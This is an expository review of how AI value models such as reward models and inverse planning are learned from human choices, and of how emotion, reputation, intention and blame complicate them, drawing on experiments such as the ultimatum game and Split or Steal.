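# Capturing emotion, social standing and accountability in learned models of human values

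## How machines learn a model of what people value

A value model is a function that scores outcomes, actions or answers by how much people would want them. Engineers fit this function to records of what people chose, how they rated things or what they wrote, instead of writing it by hand, and then use the scores to steer an AI system. The wider effort to make AI systems act in line with human values is called value alignment. Computer scientists use the term loosely. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers and found definitions that were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing.

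The most common kind of value model is the reward model, which engineers use to train another AI system, usually a language model. It learns from preference data, which record which of two answers a person liked better. Comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct version. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a real example. Someone asked two language models whether they knew who the South African president was. One replied "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and added that it is good to check the latest sources. The person preferred the second answer. A reward model trains on the question, the preferred answer and the rejected one, but these don't record whether the person cared about the correct name, the modest tone or the advice to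 check.

### From comparisons to scores

To turn comparisons into scores, engineers mostly rely on a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(a) for the score of answer a and r(b) for the score of answer b. The Bradley-Terry rule gives the chance that a person picks a over b as

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the scores. It equals one half when the gap is zero and approaches 1 as the gap grows.

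Suppose a reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer a score of 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. From the gap of 1.5, the rule predicts that people will pick Ramaphosa about 82% of the time. If 90 of 100 people then pick Ramaphosa, fitting widens the gap to about 2.2, where the predicted share is 90%. Scores of 2.2 and 0 fit as well as 102.2 and 100, because the rule uses only the gap. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and they rank answers against each other but don't show whether any of them is good.

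Most pairs of answers get very few human judgements, so the reward model has to apply what it learns from some pairs to others. To build one, engineers take a language model already trained on large amounts of text, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole network to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

The rule can also be read as a simple theory of how people choose, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. In this theory, each answer has a hidden score, random noise disturbs the comparison, and the person picks whichever answer comes out ahead. The logistic curve follows if the noise has a particular distribution.

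The reward model then stands in for the human raters. The language model answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (a method of learning by trial and reward) makes high-scoring answers more likely. A language model trained on the score alone tends to drift into odd answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original language model, weighted by τ, with a higher τ making the penalty stricter. In the ideal case, the trained model multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/τ) and then rescales. If the original model gave the Ramaphosa and Zuma answers equally often and their scores differ by 2.2, the trained model with τ = 1 gives them in a ratio of nine to one, the same as the raters' votes. With τ = 0.5, the ratio is about 81 to one. Modest gaps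 or errors in the scores can thus become near-certainties in behaviour. Engineers train image generators in much the same way, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons, but Liu and colleagues show that it still uses the Bradley-Terry rule and the single hidden score.

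### From behaviour to wants

People also reveal what they want through their behaviour, without being asked to compare options. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring a reward function that would explain that behaviour. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a colleague who walks three blocks to a fancy café although the office has a free coffee machine. People spend effort or money only when the result is worth it to them, so this colleague probably cares a good deal about coffee. To allow for imperfect choices, most such methods assume Boltzmann rationality, as described in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). Under this assumption, the probability of a choice is proportional to e^(βU), where U is its expected utility (how good its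 results would be for the person on average) and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. Choices are random at β = 0 and approach perfect as β grows. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry rule again.

Inverse planning began in cognitive science as a theory of how people interpret one another's actions. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) opens with a woman who is walking down a street, then stops, turns and runs the other way. An onlooker at once thinks of explanations, such as that she changed her mind about where to go or had just finished an errand. According to the theory, the onlooker has a rough model of how a sensible person plans, given certain desires and beliefs, and uses it to infer the desires and beliefs behind an action. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal given an action is proportional to the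 probability of the action given the goal, times the goal's prior probability. Say that one colleague in five is a coffee enthusiast, and that enthusiasts walk to the café on 60% of days and everyone else on 5%. Seeing a colleague walk there once raises the probability that they are an enthusiast from 20% to 75%. Baker and colleagues showed people animated figures moving through simple mazes, and found that models of this kind predicted people's guesses about the figures' goals well. The problem was small, though, because the figures knew the whole layout and could only want to reach places.

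### What these methods take for granted

Reward models, inverse reinforcement learning and inverse planning start from different data but usually share four assumptions.

Most alignment methods assume that preferences are stable, so they count a comparison someone made on Tuesday as evidence of what that person will want on Friday. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that most of these methods also treat preferences as asocial, meaning independent of other people's preferences and of society's norms.

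The basic Bradley-Terry model gives each option one score, shared by all raters, and treats disagreement between raters as noise. Some researchers now fit separate scores for different people or groups, but each person still has a single score for each option.

These methods treat an option as equivalent to its outcome. They draw on rational choice theory, the economic tradition that defines utility over the outcomes of choices. For a reward model, the outcome is a piece of text, and the model's input is the prompt and the answer, with no information about who was watching the rater.

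The choice rule assumes that people sometimes pick the worse option at random, so their errors average out with enough data. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which infers people's goals from written descriptions of their actions, uses the same rule and acknowledges that it accounts only for non-systematic departures from the best choice.

These are simplifications, and most of the people who use them know it. Even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who want alignment to aim at something other than preferences, accept a single reward score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip. But the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data are not ground truth the way answers to mathematical problems are. Instructions, time pressure and culture influence people's judgements, and people may make the systematic error of rewarding confident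 answers that are wrong.

### The same outcome, a different choice

Emotion, social standing, intention and responsibility can each change what people choose, even when the outcomes on offer stay the same. Much of the evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing.

An emotion follows from an appraisal, in which a person evaluates an event against their wishes and expectations. Someone selling a used car might reject an insulting bid on the spot but find the same bid acceptable the next morning. Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, produced this effect in a laboratory with a delay of about ten minutes. Students in Maastricht split 10 euros, with one making an offer and another, the responder, accepting or rejecting it. Some responders answered as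 soon as they saw the offer, while others first filled in a questionnaire, whose topic made no difference. Responders accepted 16% of 2-euro offers when they answered at once and 75% after the delay. Each condition had only 42 responders, and only some of them faced an offer that low, but offers of 1 euro showed the same pattern. The experiment did not measure anger directly. Grimm and Mengel interpret the result as the fading of an emotional impulse, and they ask which of the two decisions, if either, shows what the responder truly prefers. That question does not arise if preferences are assumed to be stable. *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind* (2022) proposes that emotion could have such effects by shaping a person's goals and beliefs, so that their actions differ from what an observer would predict without considering emotion.

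Social standing is how others in a community regard a person, including the person's reputation and status. A diner who tips modestly when alone may tip generously when eating with a new boss, even if the bill and service are the same. Psychologists call this an audience effect, a change in behaviour caused by the belief that someone is watching, and *Being watched* explains it mainly as people managing their reputations. Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, pooled 134 results from 117 papers, with 788,164 participants. People behaved slightly more generously or helpfully when others could observe them (a correlation of 0.141, or about 2% of the variation in behaviour). The effect was stronger when a real observer was present than when people merely had a sense of being watched, and stronger when the decision had real consequences. Although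 small, the effect shifts behaviour in a particular direction, which strains the assumption that errors are random. If a supervisor watched every rater, collecting more ratings would only measure the shift more precisely. Alon and colleagues point to a related weakness in simple inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that people act without considering the observer. House buyers violate this assumption when they feign disinterest to get a better price.

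An intention is what a person meant to bring about, as distinct from what their action caused. If a colleague's dinner invitation never arrives, the person misses the dinner whether the colleague mistyped the address or left them out on purpose, but they may well return the invitation only in the first case. *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) examined intention in the ultimatum game by giving the proposer only two splits to choose from. *Fairness overrides reputation* (Güney and Newell, 2013) repeated the experiment with 50 students. The offer was always 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder. It was refused by 60% of responders when the proposer could have offered an even split, 18% when the only alternative was 10 for the proposer and nothing for the responder, and 14% when the proposer had no choice. A score that depends only on the payoffs would predict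 the same refusal rate in all three cases.

Some of that difference may come from regret at missing out on 5, regardless of what the proposer intended. Güney and Newell ran the game again with a separate group of 45, this time without letting the proposer choose the split. When the alternative was an even split, the refusal rate was now 37%. The effect seems to come partly from the proposer's intention and partly from comparing the offer with the alternative. Neither factor is included in the payoffs, so both cast doubt on the assumption that an option is no more than its outcomes.

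Someone can be responsible for an outcome without intending it. When a parcel arrives a day late, the customer accepts the delay if snow closed the road but asks for a refund if the courier forgot to load it, even though the courier meant no harm. Backward-looking responsibility is credit or blame for what someone has already done. Forward-looking responsibility is the expectation that someone will act well in future, which people use to predict how things will turn out. Accountability means having to answer to others for a decision and bear the consequences of their judgement.

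The nearest laboratory counterpart to the late parcel is an experiment by Radke, Güroğlu and de Bruijn (2012), in *There's Something about a Fair Split*. Fifty responders were offered an 8 and 2 split when an even split had been available. They refused it 52.0% of the time when they believed the proposer had chosen it and 42.5% when a computer had chosen it on the proposer's behalf. In both cases they thought a real person's earnings were at stake. Radke and colleagues describe this as an effect of intention, but their design cannot separate intention from blame, because a proposer who did not choose the split neither meant it nor is to blame for it. Either way, a single score for the 8 and 2 split will not fit both refusal rates. The score would have to depend on who chose the split, which is a fact about the past. Promises raise the same difficulty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that a reward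 function that scores one moment at a time cannot easily express the wish to keep a promise unless the description of the present moment includes the promise.

### Five views of these influences

Researchers disagree about what emotion, social standing, intention and responsibility are, and so about how a value model should treat them. Some count them among the things people want, since people care about how they feel and how others see them, and think a model should score them like any other want. Others think that these influences, or at least emotion and the pursuit of status, pull choices away from what people really want, and that a model should correct for them. A third group holds that values come from emotion and inborn social drives, such as the drive for approval, so a model has to capture the process that forms them. A fourth group starts from norms and reasons. It sees these influences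 as part of how people justify their conduct to one another, and argues that AI systems should follow standards that suit their role instead of a score of preferences. Still others expect large language models to learn the patterns of emotion, intention and blame from human writing, without anyone building in a separate theory of them.

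## Emotion and reputation as further terms in what people want

In the ultimatum game, someone who turns down an offer of 2 euros out of 10 looks irrational only if money is all that person wants. If people also want fair treatment, a clear conscience and a good name, refusing may be the best way to get what they want. On this view, the game shows that a utility function of money alone leaves out things people care about, and adding terms for them lets the function represent such refusals.

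Treating emotion and reputation as further terms in what people want is the least disruptive approach for someone building a value model. People already trade feelings and reputation against money, as when a diner tips more in front of a new boss to make a good impression, and anything people trade off can go on a single scale. The choice rule and Bayes' rule stay the same. Only the description of each option has to expand, to include who gets what, who expected what and who is watching.

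### Disliking an unequal split

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, started from a puzzle in laboratory experiments. People who bargain one to one turn down unfair offers, yet people in competitive markets accept wildly unequal results. Fehr and Schmidt proposed that some people are inequity averse, meaning that they dislike having less than others and also, usually less strongly, dislike having more. For two people with payoffs x_i and x_j, the utility of person i is

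U_i = x_i − α · max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β · max(x_i − x_j, 0)

The weight α is how much utility person i loses for each unit by which they are behind, and β is how much they lose for each unit by which they are ahead. With more than two people, the formula averages the gaps over all the others. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α. Someone who is ahead and has a β of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the person behind, because giving it away closes the gap by two dollars. At a β of 1, they would be willing to throw a dollar away to shrink their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt thought implausible. Fehr and Schmidt set no upper limit on α. A person with an α of 4 would be willing to give up a dollar to take 1.25 dollars from someone who is ahead.

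In the 8 and 2 split, accepting gives the responder 2 − 6α and refusing gives 0, so any responder with an α above one third refuses. The same weights can produce very different behavior in another setting. Fehr and Schmidt showed that under some competitive conditions, a single selfish player can lead many strongly inequity-averse players to act selfishly too, because holding out for a fair deal achieves nothing if someone else will take the unfair one. A learner trained only on these people's market behavior would represent them as caring only about money.

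But the formula still scores outcomes, so it gives the 8 and 2 split the same utility whatever else the proposer could have offered. It cannot explain why refusals in Güney and Newell's experiment depended on the alternative. Fehr and Schmidt accepted that intentions matter and said it would be desirable to model them, but left them out because the mathematics gets much harder and the main existing model covered only two-person games.

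### Repaying kindness

That existing model came from *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (Rabin, 1993). Rabin assumed that people will make sacrifices to help those who are kind to them and to punish those who are unkind, and that they do both more readily when the sacrifice is small. He then used a small example to show that no way of scoring outcomes can capture this behavior.

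A woman and a man each choose between the opera and a boxing match. Both want to go together, but she prefers the opera and he prefers boxing. Suppose she expects him at the boxing and believes he expects her there too. His choice is good for both of them, so she has nothing to avenge and goes to the boxing. Now suppose she still expects him at the boxing but believes he expects her at the opera. Then he is giving up an evening together to spoil hers. If she resents this enough, she will go to the opera and spoil his.

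His action and her options are the same in both cases, but the first case requires her to rank "both at the boxing" above "she at the opera, he at the boxing", and the second requires the reverse. No single set of scores for the four outcomes can produce both rankings, so her utility must depend partly on her beliefs about his motives.

Economists call this belief-dependent utility, a measure of satisfaction that depends on what people believe or expect as well as on what happens. Psychological game theory, which began in the 1980s, studies games between people who have such utilities. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, survey the field and give a compact formula for reciprocity:

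U_i = (i's money) + θ · (i's kindness to j) · (j's kindness to i)

A person's kindness is the payoff they expect to give the other person, minus the midpoint between the most and the least they could have given. It is negative when they expect to give less than the midpoint. The product of the two people's kindnesses is positive when both have the same sign, so repaying meanness with meanness raises utility. The parameter θ measures how much a person cares about reciprocating.

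We can apply the formula to Güney and Newell's three versions of the 8 and 2 offer. We assume that the proposer expects the responder to accept. Accepting gives the proposer 8 and refusing gives nothing, so the responder's kindness is 4 for accepting and −4 for refusing.

| Proposer's alternative | Kindness of offering 2 | Utility of accepting | Utility of refusing | Refusals in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
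| 5 and 5 | 2 − 3.5 = −1.5 | 2 − 6θ | 6θ | 60% |
| 10 and 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 + 4θ | −4θ | 18% |
| None | 0 | 2 | 0 | 14% |

The formula predicts that any responder with θ above one sixth will refuse when the proposer could have offered an even split, and that nobody will refuse in the other two rows. It accounts for the large difference in refusals, which inequity aversion could not, but it doesn't explain the 14% and 18% who refused in those rows. It also does not easily explain why some responders in the experiment by Radke and colleagues refused a split that a computer had chosen. Dislike of inequality would explain those refusals. Both motives seem to affect responders' choices, and some economists have built models that include both.

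### Guilt, promises and anger

Guilt gets a similar treatment. Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe a traveller who takes a taxi from the airport in a foreign country and tips exactly what she thinks the driver expects, because she would feel guilty about giving less. If she has M dollars, tips t, and the driver expects τ, her utility is

U = (M − t) − θ · max(τ − t, 0)

Say she has 20 dollars, θ is 1.5 and the driver expects 5. If she tips nothing, she keeps 20 dollars but feels 7.5 of guilt, for a total of 12.5. If she tips 5, she keeps 15 and feels no guilt, which is the highest total any tip gives. Had the driver expected only 2, with everything else the same, she would have tipped 2. With a θ below 1, she would tip nothing.

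The traveller who tips 5 never feels guilty. Guilt affects her choice only because she wants to avoid it, so a record of what people felt when they chose would not show its effect.

The guilt term can also model promises, which work by changing what the other person expects. In a trust game, one player can keep a safe 5 or trust a partner. The partner can then share, which gives each of them 10, or grab 14 and leave the first player with nothing. Grabbing is worth 14 minus θ times what the first player expected to earn. A sensible player who chose to trust must have expected at least 5, so a partner who works this out will share if θ is above 0.8. If the partner has promised to share and the first player fully believes it, the expectation rises to 10, and the partner will share if θ is above 0.4.

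Guilt and reciprocity make opposite predictions in the trust game, so an experimenter who measures what people expect can tell the two apart. This helps answer the objection that a function with this many adjustable terms could fit any behaviour and therefore explains nothing. The more confident the first player is that the partner will share, the more guilt the partner would feel about grabbing, which makes the partner more willing to share. But the same confidence makes the first player's trust less kind, because that player expects the partner to end up with 10 instead of 14. A partner who only repays kindness therefore becomes less willing to share.

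Anger also involves blame. In a model that Battigalli and Dufwenberg developed with Alec Smith, a person's frustration is the gap between what they expected to earn and the most they can still expect. Frustrated people will give up earnings to hurt whoever they blame, and the model has three versions, each with a different way of assigning blame. The survey illustrates them with a frustrated player called Penny, who can punish one of three others. If she is willing to lash out at anyone, she punishes Don, whom she can hurt most cheaply. If she blames only people who could have prevented the loss, she spares Don, who had no choice to make, and punishes Ben. If she blames only people who meant to cause it, she also spares Ben, who could not have known what his choice would lead to, and punishes Abe. Battigalli and Dufwenberg leave it to experiments to determine which version is right, and suggest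 that the answer may depend on how tired people are or how much beer they have drunk.

### What the audience can see

The same mathematics covers reputation. In one well-known experiment, a person rolls a die in private, reports the number and earns that amount, except that a six earns nothing. Nobody can check the report. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg, whose 2018 model appears in the survey, assume that the person dislikes looking like a cheat:

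U = (amount reported) − θ · (how far the audience thinks the person overstated the roll)

Universal honesty cannot last among such people. If everyone told the truth, the audience would believe every report, and anyone could claim 5 without arousing suspicion. Universal lying cannot last either when θ is above 2. If everyone claimed 5, the audience would assume an average overstatement of 2.5, and the embarrassment would outweigh the payoff of 5. A person would do better to report a six and earn nothing. The model therefore predicts partial lying when θ is above 2.

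If the audience can see the die, the model instead predicts that people with a θ above 1 tell the truth and everyone else claims 5, even though the payments and possible reports are the same as before. Standard game theory ignores what onlookers learn after the last move, since it cannot affect anyone's payoff. Here people's behavior depends on what onlookers learn, so the utility function can include the audience effects that Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson measured.

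### From one choice to twenty emotions

Economists generally use these formulas to predict choices, but a value model has to infer from a person's choice what they wanted. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, did this for a British television game called Split or Steal, then predicted how people would expect the players to feel.

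On a game show, two players face a pot of money, and each secretly chooses to split or steal. If both split, each takes half. If only one steals, that player takes everything. If both steal, they get nothing. Stealing never earns a player less than splitting, but contestants split about half the time. The model has three modules, which follow an onlooker's reasoning from a player's choice to the player's emotion.

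The first module is an inverse planning model in which players weigh money and the two kinds of inequality in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, and have some belief about what the opponent will do. Each simulated player gets a different set of weights. The model then uses Bayes' rule to find which weights make the observed choice likely.

The show has a studio audience and television viewers, so players also have reputations to think about. Houlihan and colleagues could have added a fixed bonus for splitting. Instead, each simulated player forecasts what a rational observer would infer about the player's own weights from each choice, and cares about that forecast. This is a second-order preference, a preference about what other people think one's preferences are. In simplified form,

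U(choice) = (utility from money and fairness) − a · (greed others will infer) + b · (dislike of taking advantage others will infer) + c · (dislike of losing out others will infer)

The weights a, b and c differ between players, and the reputation terms grow with the size of the pot. A player with a high b may split to look fair, and one with a high c may steal to look like someone nobody can exploit. When Houlihan and colleagues asked people to judge players from a single choice, their answers closely resembled the model's. People thought players who split cared less about money and more about appearing fair, and players who stole cared more about appearing tough.

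The second module computes the player's appraisals. Take a pot of 100,000 dollars and a player, Arthur, who splits while his opponent Bella steals. Suppose he had thought there was a 70% chance that she would split. The module makes four kinds of calculation, which look like this for money alone:

- Achieved utility is what the outcome is worth to him. He got nothing.
- Prediction error is the outcome minus what he expected. He expected 35,000 dollars on average, so the error is −35,000.
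- The counterfactual for his own choice compares the outcome with what he would have had if he had chosen differently. Stealing would also have left him with nothing, so the difference is zero.
- The counterfactual for her choice compares the outcome with what he would have had if Bella had split. He would have been 50,000 dollars better off.

The actual model compresses large sums, multiplies by how much the player cares about money, and weights each counterfactual by how likely the other choice was. It repeats these calculations for inequality and reputation, which can give different results. For example, if Arthur had stolen, he would have been no richer, but Bella would not have left with all the money.

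The third module turns the appraisals into predicted strengths for 20 emotions, including joy, envy, guilt, relief and embarrassment. Houlihan and colleagues showed 554 people the outcomes of games and asked what the player would feel. They then fitted a formula for each emotion to the answers, rather than writing the formulas by hand. Gratitude, for example, increases with the money won, with how far it exceeds expectations, and with how much the opponent could have taken but didn't.

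They then tested the model on the predictions of another 1,512 people about 20 specific players, each with a photograph and a short description such as "Software engineer at Google". On a scale where 1 means the model's numbers match people's exactly, the full model scored 0.854. A version that ignored what the player's choice revealed about their motives scored 0.762, and a version in which players cared only about money scored 0.663. The money-only version did badly on envy, guilt, gratitude and respect, as one might expect, but it also got joy wrong. For a given pot, people predicted about as much joy for a player who split and took half as for one who stole and took it all.

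However, the money-only version lacked counterfactuals as well as social terms, and the missing counterfactuals may explain part of its deficit. The comparison still shows that the amount won and the amount expected are not enough to predict people's expectations. Only the full model had much success at predicting how those expectations would differ from one player to another. People expected the engineer to be more envious than a city councillor after splitting and losing, and the model predicted this. Its agreement with people on such differences was 0.439, against 0.089 and 0.116 for the reduced versions. People often disagreed with one another about these differences.

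### The cost of sharing a burrito

Split or Steal has two choices and known payoffs, and everyday life rarely does. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, moved the approach into ordinary situations with a different social term. When two people do something together, their cost is

cost = effort + discomfort

discomfort = risk · (1 − intimacy)^γ

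Risk is how much an action exposes people to each other, for instance through touch, shared saliva or private information. Intimacy runs from 0 for a completely formal relationship to 1 for a completely intimate one. The exponent γ sets how the discomfort fades as intimacy grows. The model treats the pair as a single planner that weighs how much the two people want something against its drawbacks.

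Suppose two people can share a burrito by taking turns biting it, with a risk of 0.8 and γ equal to 1. The discomfort is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for coworkers with an intimacy of 0.2, and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for a couple with an intimacy of 0.9. If we ignore effort, measure desire on the same scale from 0 to 1, and assume that people share only when their desire exceeds the discomfort, the coworkers share only if their desire is above 0.64, and the couple only if theirs is above 0.08. An onlooker who began with every level of desire equally likely would, after seeing them share, estimate an average desire of 0.82 for the coworkers and 0.54 for the couple. If they declined instead, the estimate would fall to 0.32 for the coworkers, who may just have been embarrassed, and to 0.04 for the couple, who had almost no other reason to decline.

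Effort matters because the pair could fetch a knife. Say the effort carries a penalty of 0.3 and the knife reduces the risk to 0.1. For the coworkers, the total penalty is then 0.38, well below the 0.64 for sharing bites. If they share bites anyway, the knife was probably far away. The couple would not bother with a knife.

Chen and colleagues tested whether people reason like this in six preregistered experiments with 1,554 participants in the United States. Participants read short stories about two people and rated their beliefs before and after learning what the pair did. In some experiments, the story specified the relationship and participants judged how much the pair wanted the food. In others, the story said how much the pair wanted the food and participants judged the relationship. The last two experiments replaced food with activities such as sharing a chapstick, sleeping under one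 blanket or comparing salaries.

People's judgements shifted in the directions the formula predicts. Sharing was stronger evidence of desire in formal relationships, and declining was stronger evidence of indifference in intimate ones. Sharing bites suggested intimacy, but less so when the pair were very hungry or the knife was hard to get. The model's predictions correlated with people's average ratings for each condition at 0.991 in the experiments on desire for food, 0.987 in those on relationships and 0.988 in those without food. When the weights were fitted only to the food stories, the correlation for those without food was still 0.977, which suggests that the discomfort term doesn't just fit the peculiarities of eating.

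Chen and colleagues also tested the model with parts removed. Without discomfort, it gave almost the same answer for coworkers as for couples and could not infer a relationship. With only discomfort, it correctly treated shared bites as a sign of intimacy but ignored hunger and distant knives.

Correlations this close to 1 need careful interpretation because averaging removes most of the disagreement between people. The experimental conditions accounted for between 21% and 48% of the variation in individual answers. The advantage over the standard model was large when participants judged relationships, which the standard model cannot represent, and much smaller when they judged desire. After looking at the errors, Chen and colleagues added a rule that gives more weight to relevant alternatives when an action is surprising. In their preregistered analysis, the discomfort term did not reliably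 improve predictions of individual answers in two of the three experiments on desire. The results are strong evidence that people take relationships into account, but weaker evidence for this exact formula.

Such a term could help a value model account for propriety without a separate rule. For example, a travel assistant that included it would book two rooms for two colleagues and one for a couple on the same budget.

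### Observers, actors and hand-picked terms

Both of these inverse planning models describe what observers infer, which may differ from what the people involved feel. Houlihan and colleagues say that they model people's intuitive theory of emotion and did not test whether it is accurate. The pairs in Chen and colleagues' stories are fictional, so there is no real desire to check the guesses against. People make systematic mistakes about each other's emotions, and a value model built on their intuitions would inherit those mistakes. A defender of these models can argue that a machine that understands people as well as other people do would already be a great advance. The economic models, by contrast, describe the person choosing, and experiments can test them against real choices.

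A second difficulty is that researchers choose the terms for each setting. Houlihan and colleagues chose money, inequality and reputation because those seemed to matter in Split or Steal, and they say each module fits that game. Even simple terms need correcting. Suppose the proposer in an ultimatum game could also set off a bomb that cost both players 100. The bomb would lower the midpoint in the kindness formula, and a greedy offer would count as generous. Economists fix this by leaving out options that hurt everyone, though they disagree about how. The guilt formula has a similar problem. If the taxi driver expects the whole wallet, the traveller may find him obnoxious and enjoy giving him nothing, but the formula predicts that she would feel more guilt than if he expected less.

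Ong, Soh and colleagues (2019), in *Applying Probabilistic Programming to Affective Computing*, raised a broader worry about representing emotions as numbers. A model may record that John's anger is 6 out of 7, but predicting what he will do next also requires knowing whom he is angry at, what he is angry about, and whether his anger will pass in a minute or last for life. They accepted that appraisal might reduce to a simple sum of features in a gamble or a laboratory game, but thought it far more complicated elsewhere.

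Language models can now do much of the manual work that had kept inverse planning models limited to mazes and game shows. Chen and colleagues asked a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, what else the pair in their stories might have done, rather than listing the options by hand. It usually produced two to four alternatives. They then had it rate how well each action met the pair's goal, how much effort it took and how much it exposed them to each other. The inverse planning model took those ratings as input. The researchers still decided that discomfort should depend on risk and intimacy, and they left out rank and professional roles. They also did not check the ratings in this study against human ones. They prompted the language model to answer as an ordinary American adult, so its risk scores would probably be too high for places where colleagues routinely eat from one dish.

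Even with the right terms, belief-dependent utility can weaken the link between choices and wants. Battigalli and Dufwenberg show this with disappointment. Suppose someone chooses between a sure $0.70 and a coin flip for $2 or nothing, and loses one unit of utility for every dollar the result falls short of what they expected. If they plan to take the sure money, they expect $0.70. Taking it is worth 0.70, and switching to the coin flip is worth 0.65, because half the time they would get nothing and be disappointed. If they plan to flip the coin, they expect $1. Flipping is then worth 0.50, and switching to the sure money is worth 0.40. Either plan is therefore rational once the person has made it. An observer who sees them take the $0.70 learns what they had planned, but cannot conclude that a person with different wants would have chosen differently.

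The richer function also needs more data. Fitting the guilt term requires data on what the traveller thought the driver expected, and fitting the reputation terms requires data on what a player thought the audience would infer. Ordinary preference data contain neither. The mathematics allows engineers to add these beliefs as inputs, but someone has to measure them or infer them from the same choices they are supposed to explain.

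## Emotion and status-seeking as distortions of what people want

A waitress at a retirement party in Fort Lauderdale began to choke and, embarrassed, ran into the women's restroom. Luckily, someone else was there. Her embarrassment seems to have interfered with her wish to live. If embarrassment were just another term in her utility function, her choice would mean that she was willing to risk death to avoid a scene. Few people would accept that as a description of her values, and she probably wouldn't either.

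Some economists and computer scientists treat anger, fear, envy and the wish to impress as distortions of what people want. On this view, a model of how people choose has to include these influences to interpret their choices correctly, but a model of what people value should leave them out. Suppose a customer buys expensive watches right after seeing what the neighbours own. A shopping assistant that takes the purchases at face value will infer that the customer loves watches and recommend more. One that accounts for envy may infer that the customer would rather have the money.

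### The hot-cold empathy gap

The economist George Loewenstein supplied some of the best psychological evidence for this view. He argued that people in a calm, "cold" state underestimate how much a strong feeling will change what they do when they are in a "hot" state, an error called the hot-cold empathy gap. The gap appears with hunger, pain and drug cravings, and the waitress example comes from a paper on whether it also appears with embarrassment.

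In *The Illusion of Courage in Self-Predictions*, Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2012) offered 61 students $2 each to tell a funny story in front of their class five days later. In the control group, 10 of 30 agreed. When the researchers asked again on the day, 6 of those 10 backed out, and nobody who had declined changed their mind. The other 31 students watched an 82-second clip from the horror film *The Shining* before giving their first answer. Only 2 agreed, and neither went through with it.

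The film clip is the best evidence for distortion, because it contained nothing about telling jokes to classmates and so gave the students no reason to change their answer. In a second experiment, anger had the same effect as fear. In a third, people who had just exercised, which tends to reduce anxiety, were more willing to embarrass themselves. The first experiment was small, though, and the researchers did not measure what anyone felt, relying instead on earlier work showing that the film clips and exercise change people's mood.

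It is less clear which of the two answers was the mistake. Van Boven and Loewenstein attribute the error to the calm students, who failed to foresee how nervous they would be. The frightened students predicted their own behaviour better, although so few of them agreed at the start that few could change their minds. So the empathy gap shows that people want different things in different states, and that the calm state is a poor guide to what they will want when afraid. To conclude that emotion distorts what people want, we need a further reason to trust the calm answer.

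### Putting the bias into the choice model

Standard inverse planning treats every departure from the best choice as random noise. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) modelled some of these departures as the result of a specific bias instead. They gave the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model can predict this person's smoking perfectly and still be wrong about what they value.

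The bias they chose was hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward that arrives after a delay d counts for only

reward / (1 + kd)

where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and d in days, 100 dollars today beats 110 dollars tomorrow, which counts for only 55. But if both payments are a month away, the 100 dollars after 30 days counts for 3.23 and the 110 dollars after 31 days for 3.44, so the same person would rather wait. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind.

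Evans and colleagues built hyperbolic discounting into simulated people who walk around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. One of them, Alice, sets off for a vegetarian café but passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. Each place has one payoff on arrival and another a step later. For example, donuts might be worth 10 at once and −6 afterwards, a total of 4, while the café is worth 4 at once and 6 afterwards, a total of 10. With a discount rate of k = 1, each payoff is divided by one plus the number of steps until it arrives. When the donut shop is three steps away and the café four, donuts count for 1.3 and the café for 1.8, so Alice heads for the café. At the door of the donut shop, donuts count for 7 and the café, now one step away, for 4, so she now prefers donuts. Alice is naive about her own impatience and doesn't foresee this change. Another walker, Beth, has similar tastes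 but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it.

The program uses inverse planning to infer a walker's wants, beliefs and impatience together from their path. In one test, a person ate at the donut store on two trips out of three. A model without the bias infers that this person prefers donuts and must treat the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, which is only slightly better than even but reverses the obvious reading of the data. Human judges reasoned similarly. When 120 people rated several explanations for paths like Alice's and Beth's, they gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation and avoiding it, although they had already seen the walker choose the café on earlier trips.

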